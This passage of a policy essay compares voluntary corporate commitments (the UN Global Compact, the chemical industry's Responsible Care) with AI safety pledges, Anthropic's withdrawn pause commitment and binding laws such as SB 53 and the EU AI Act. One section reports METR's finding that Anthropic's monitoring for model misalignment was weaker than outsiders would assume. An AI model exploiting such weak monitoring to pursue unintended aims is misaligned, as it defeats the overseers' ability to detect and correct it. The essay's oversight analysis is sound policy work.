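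Thrall thinks membership makes companies more willing to reply to allegations because the UN's standing limits the damage to their reputations. The draft presents the results as the opposite of what bluewashing would produce, since members became more open. That openness has some value to the people making the allegations, but a flat denial also counts as a reply. Thrall's explanation is also close to the critics' own, because in both the UN's name makes an accusation less harmful to a company, whether or not the company has fixed the problem.

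The strongest evidence in the Compact's favour comes from *Do Corporate Social Responsibility Engagements Lead to Real Environmental, Social, and Governance Impact?* (Li and Wu, 2020), which used a database of negative environmental, social and governance incidents involving companies around the world from 2007 to 2015. Privately held companies had significantly fewer incidents after joining the Compact, but publicly listed companies did not.

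Kosdrosky (2017) reports that the two researchers blame short-term pressure from the stock market, which discourages listed companies from spending money on such efforts. Listed companies with consumer brands were an exception, because their customers gave them a commercial reason to follow through. The difference between listed and private companies fits the finding of Berliner and Prakash, who studied only listed companies. The private companies' improvement is also evidence against the view that members always shirk without inspections, since they had no inspectors either. Extra scrutiny after joining is unlikely to explain that improvement, because it would normally bring more incidents to light.

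Bluewashing in the full sense also requires outsiders to reward a company for its membership, which Berliner and Prakash did not measure. Customers have to notice the logo, believe it means something and not hear about the company's actual record. In a 2016 literature review, Shawn Pope and Arild Wæraas argued that this kind of washing is rare. That may be true for a logo few shoppers would recognise, but the chemical industry's experience suggests that a voluntary programme can protect reputations even while its members' conduct lags behind.

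### Responsible Care before outside audits

The American chemical industry's trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988, after the disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, and a leak at the company's plant in West Virginia. All members of the association had to follow the programme's codes on pollution, safety and health. Like the Compact, it relied on companies to assess themselves. From 1996 companies could volunteer for a review by their peers, but the reviewers did not look at emissions or check whether a plant was breaking the law. As of 2000, the association had never expelled a member for breaking the codes.

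The programme seems to have helped the industry's image. An accident at one chemical company can hurt others, because the public and investors may think worse of the whole industry. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that this harm decreased after the industry set up its self-regulatory body.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, polluted more than other chemical companies and improved more slowly. Their data came from the government's register of toxic emissions and covered 1987 to 1996, according to the Duke Chronicle (2002). Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by 15.9 per cent relative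 to similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so this was equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress.

The record on accidents was better. The same two researchers studied accidents separately in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). An early version of a later study, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic), lists that paper among those that found self-regulation improved performance. One possible reason for the difference is that an explosion is expensive for the company that has it, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours.

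### Responsible Care after outside audits

The association announced an overhaul in 2002. From 2005, members had to hire accredited outside firms to audit their headquarters and a sample of their plants, and to renew the certification every three years. This change is the closest thing to a test of how adding third-party verification, meaning checks by someone other than the company or the programme's own members, would affect the Compact.

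Berliner and Prakash thought the test had succeeded. They cited a 2013 draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, as evidence that members began to pollute less than non-members once the audits started. The draft does not quite show that, because the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups' rates of decline. Average emissions at members' plants fell from about 150,000 pounds a year to 100,000, while those at other plants fell from 64,000 to 48,000. Members made the larger cut in pounds, but they started from a much higher level and still polluted more at the end.

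The published version, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna's *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), is even less favourable. It used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, accounted for companies choosing whether to join, and found no statistically discernible average effect of certification on emissions. A companion study of 1,136 plants, Li, Khanna and Vidovic's *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (2018), found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

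The most likely explanation is that the auditors certified only that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and tracking its progress. A company can have an excellent system of this kind without meeting any particular limit on pollution. The incentive-based view is that someone must check the conduct itself and punish failures, so Responsible Care was only a partial test of it. Auditors can also be too lenient. Thrall cites research showing that factory auditors are prone to corruption and that they report fewer violations when the factory's owner commissioned the audit.

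Law may also have played a part. Vidovic and colleagues note in their draft that government rules covered 75 per cent of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13 per cent in 1988. Non-members had to obey those rules too, which left less for a voluntary programme to add.

The association modelled its audits on ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard that also requires outside certification. The evidence on that standard is mixed. Potoski and Prakash found that certified American plants cut their emissions more than other plants did, and Toffel found the same with a different method. King, Lenox and Terlaak found that certification indicated ongoing effort but did not correlate with lower emissions. Several of the early favourable studies are weak evidence because they relied on surveys of companies that had chosen to be certified. Outside audits of management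 systems appear to help in some settings, but a programme cannot count on them to reduce pollution.

Responsible Care still uses outside audits, and nearly 1,200 facilities now undergo them, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025). The association reports that its members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 per cent since 2017. It gives no figure for chemical companies outside the programme, so its figures don't show how much of the reduction would have happened anyway.

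## Voluntary AI commitments and binding AI rules compared

Since 2023, governments have persuaded AI companies to sign several sets of voluntary safety pledges. Like members of the Compact, companies that sign gain a public association with a respected institution and mostly report on themselves. But many of the pledges are more specific than the Ten Principles, and outsiders have begun to check some of them. California and the European Union have also passed laws that regulators can enforce with fines, although companies still write the main safety documents under these laws.

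### The Compact's own guidance on AI

The Compact advises its members on AI. In a report on generative AI produced with the consultancy Accenture, it presents the Ten Principles as a framework for responsible conduct. The Compact's *Responsible AI Navigator* lists that report alongside others, including a March 2026 report in which the Thomson Reuters Foundation found a significant gap between companies' adoption of AI and their governance of it. The Compact's *Responsible & Sustainable AI Hub* directs companies to similar material on human rights checks.

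These resources are optional and add no reporting requirements. A member that builds or uses AI still reports through the annual Communication on Progress.

The Compact's AI publications apply its principles to the technology but do not compare its procedures with those of AI pledges. Researchers who study the pledges mostly compare them with other AI policies. The parallels between the Compact and the pledges are therefore inferences from how the schemes work, and nobody has tested them directly.

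### The five parts side by side

The table compares the Compact with voluntary AI pledges and two laws, California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act. SB 53 deals with the most powerful AI models. The EU AI Act is much broader, but the table includes only its rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

| | UN Global Compact | Voluntary AI pledges | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
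|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who lends their name | The UN | A government or summit host; nobody for a company's own policy | Nobody | Nobody, though the European Commission lists the signatories of its code |
| How specific the promise is | Ten general principles | From exact safeguards to testing "where appropriate" | Exact on what to publish, not on how safe a model must be | Duties to test models and reduce risks, with limits that companies propose |
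| Who reports | The company | The company, if anyone | The company, to the public and the state | The company, mainly to the regulator |
| Who checks | Nobody, unless outsiders choose to | Researchers, or evaluators the company invites | State officials, with no compulsory audit | The Commission's AI Office, plus outside evaluators under the code |
| What happens on breach | A change of status or delisting, mostly for missed reports | Bad publicity | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

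### An audit of the White House pledges

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. The commitments included testing their models by simulating attacks and misuse, protecting the models from theft, and reporting publicly on what the models could and could not do. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The White House created no system for monitoring whether the companies kept the commitments.

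In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every question, and the whole team settled any disagreements. A company earned a point only if it had published enough evidence itself by the end of 2024. The two researchers initially agreed on about 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the team attributed many of the disagreements to the commitments' vague wording.

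The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with 13.3 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17 per cent in one place, where it scores the software company Palantir at zero, and as 22.9 per cent in another, where it scores Palantir at 100 per cent. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero.

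A company that scored zero may still have good security and keep the details private to avoid helping thieves, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Some high scores are also misleading, because companies got credit for labelling AI-generated images and sound even if they made no models that produce them. The audit therefore mainly measures disclosure, much like the UN inspectors' comparison of Compact reports with the reporting guide.

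The scores also can't show whether companies did anything because of the pledge. All 16 published information about their models' capabilities, but Wang and colleagues note that companies have a market incentive to do this anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the standard for sharing non-public information with the government. Berliner and Prakash would expect this pattern, in which companies first do what is cheap or useful to them, but the audit did not measure what each step cost.

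### Vague terms in Seoul and Paris

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would test for severe risks and what it would do if it found them. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below these thresholds.

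That is a far more definite promise than anything in the Ten Principles. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had reached them, so two companies could keep the same promise while accepting very different risks.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026, is looser. According to the text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers will disclose their models' known risks and keep the means to shut models down. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that allows little outside testing could argue that its existing practice already meets this standard. The text has no deadlines or penalties. It includes a promise to comply with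 safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this adds little where there are none.

The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories, while Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Google and Meta had signed a different pledge at the White House in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as a voluntary accord among six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

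### Anthropic's withdrawn commitment to pause

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It described levels of capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each level would require. Anthropic committed to pausing development and release if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

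On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. It kept its existing safeguards, but turned its promise of stronger protection against theft by hostile governments into a recommendation for the whole industry.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it was hard to persuade others to act. Politicians had become less interested in safety rules. And one company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards, since the research organisation RAND considered the highest level of security "currently not possible". An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

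The old commitment was also weaker than many people had believed. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund point out that the policy also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could be very expensive. They disliked the change at first but came to think that candour was better than a promise the company would not keep. But the blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word.

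In place of the pause, Anthropic now publishes safety goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers some models it uses only internally and explains why it decided to proceed. But as Williams and Freund note, the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out. It can also keep changing the policy, and had issued three further versions by the end of May 2026.

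A Compact member cannot rewrite the Ten Principles, but they are so general that it would rarely need to. Anthropic's commitment was specific enough for outsiders to see exactly what the company had removed. This made the company easier to criticise, but did not stop it from withdrawing the promise before a pause became necessary.

### What outside evaluators can find

Some AI companies let outsiders examine more than their published reports. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports. In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody intended.

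They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also suggested that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have thought.

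METR went well beyond Responsible Care's audits of management systems by testing whether the company's evidence supported its conclusion. Someone who read only the public report could not have learned about the monitoring problem.

However, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. But an evaluator may write more cautiously if it knows the company can block publication.

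In the same month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. The first results appeared in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

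Despite this greater access, the public could not see most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable concern, and METR was free to disclose that there were redactions and how much its findings depended on the redacted evidence. But readers have to trust METR's judgement, and METR relies on access that Anthropic gives voluntarily.

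### What SB 53 and the EU AI Act require

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and explain any major change within 30 days. They must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

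All developers of such models, whatever their revenue, must report serious safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers and bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold.

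The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025. All developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, protect them from theft, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office, which can demand information and evaluate a model itself. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the market. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million.

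A company may show that it complies by signing the Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, or by other means. Meta refused to sign. The code's safety chapter asks companies to write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each model. They must also normally use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. SB 53 requires developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any.

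It is too early to tell how strictly officials will enforce either law, or whether the fines will change what companies do. California's law had been in force for 11 months at the start of December 2026. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

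Both laws rely on the companies' own documents, partly because the voluntary frameworks came first. Williams and Freund describe those frameworks as a foundation for SB 53 and the EU rules, and Anthropic counts their influence on legislation as one of its policy's successes. In this case, voluntary commitments helped shape binding law, which is some evidence against the charge that they always displace it.

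But a company that writes its own framework has some control over what the law can enforce. Under SB 53, a developer that publishes modest safeguards only has to follow those. Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, so its Responsible Scaling Policy can contain goals that the compliance framework leaves out. Even so, the laws remove some choices that the Compact leaves to its members. A large developer cannot avoid SB 53 by declining to join, and a false report can lead to a lawsuit.

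### The case against early or rigid law

Anthropic's experience is one of the better arguments against detailed rules. When it wrote its first policy in 2023, its models were essentially chat programs. By 2026 they could browse the web, write and run software and carry out long tasks by themselves, and the company had found its thresholds much harder to apply than it expected. If a legislature had copied those thresholds into law in 2023, companies might still be spending money to meet tests that Anthropic no longer trusted.

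Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let companies try different methods, aim for something more useful than avoiding lawsuits, and apply one approach across countries with different legal systems. They note that there was little evidence on whether voluntary or mandatory AI policies work better, because most were so new.

These are good reasons not to fix technical limits in a statute too early. They are weaker reasons to oppose duties to report accidents, protect whistleblowers and tell the truth about risks, because those duties don't depend on a particular test. SB 53 consists largely of such duties. The EU goes further by requiring companies to reduce risks, but it leaves much of the detail to a code that is easier to revise than the law.

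Anthropic's complaint about competitors is an argument for regulation. If a company falls behind by being more careful than its rivals, a rule that binds all of them would solve the problem. Williams and Freund make this point and think Anthropic should campaign harder for such rules. The current UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, also wants more than voluntary promises. In November 2026 he called for "credible and independent oversight" and compared AI with aviation and medicine, where the public trusts products because their makers are accountable, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

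### Where the comparison with the Compact fails

Only a dozen or so companies have published AI safety frameworks, and journalists, researchers and governments watch the largest of them far more closely than most Compact members. Georg Kell's argument that a public promise exposes a company to criticism is therefore more convincing for AI developers. The White House audit is consistent with this. The six highest scorers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, averaged 74.4 per cent, against 40.7 per cent for the other ten companies. But those six also have more money and staff for publishing documents, so scrutiny may not explain their higher scores.

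AI promises are also often easier to test than the vaguer of the Ten Principles. An outsider can check whether a company published a framework or had a model evaluated before release.

Competition also works differently in AI. A clothing company that removes forced labour from its factories helps the workers there even if its rivals do nothing. An AI company that pauses development may achieve little if another soon releases an equally dangerous model. Anthropic argues that a pause could make things worse by letting less careful developers take the lead. That argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep selling its products, but the problem it describes is a real obstacle to relying on one company's promise.

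The most important difference is the harm that could follow a broken promise. The Compact relies on bad publicity, which usually comes after the damage. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Losing customers would not undo that harm, and a company could not recover model weights once thieves had copied them. For risks of this kind, somebody has to check the safeguards before the company trains, uses or releases the model.
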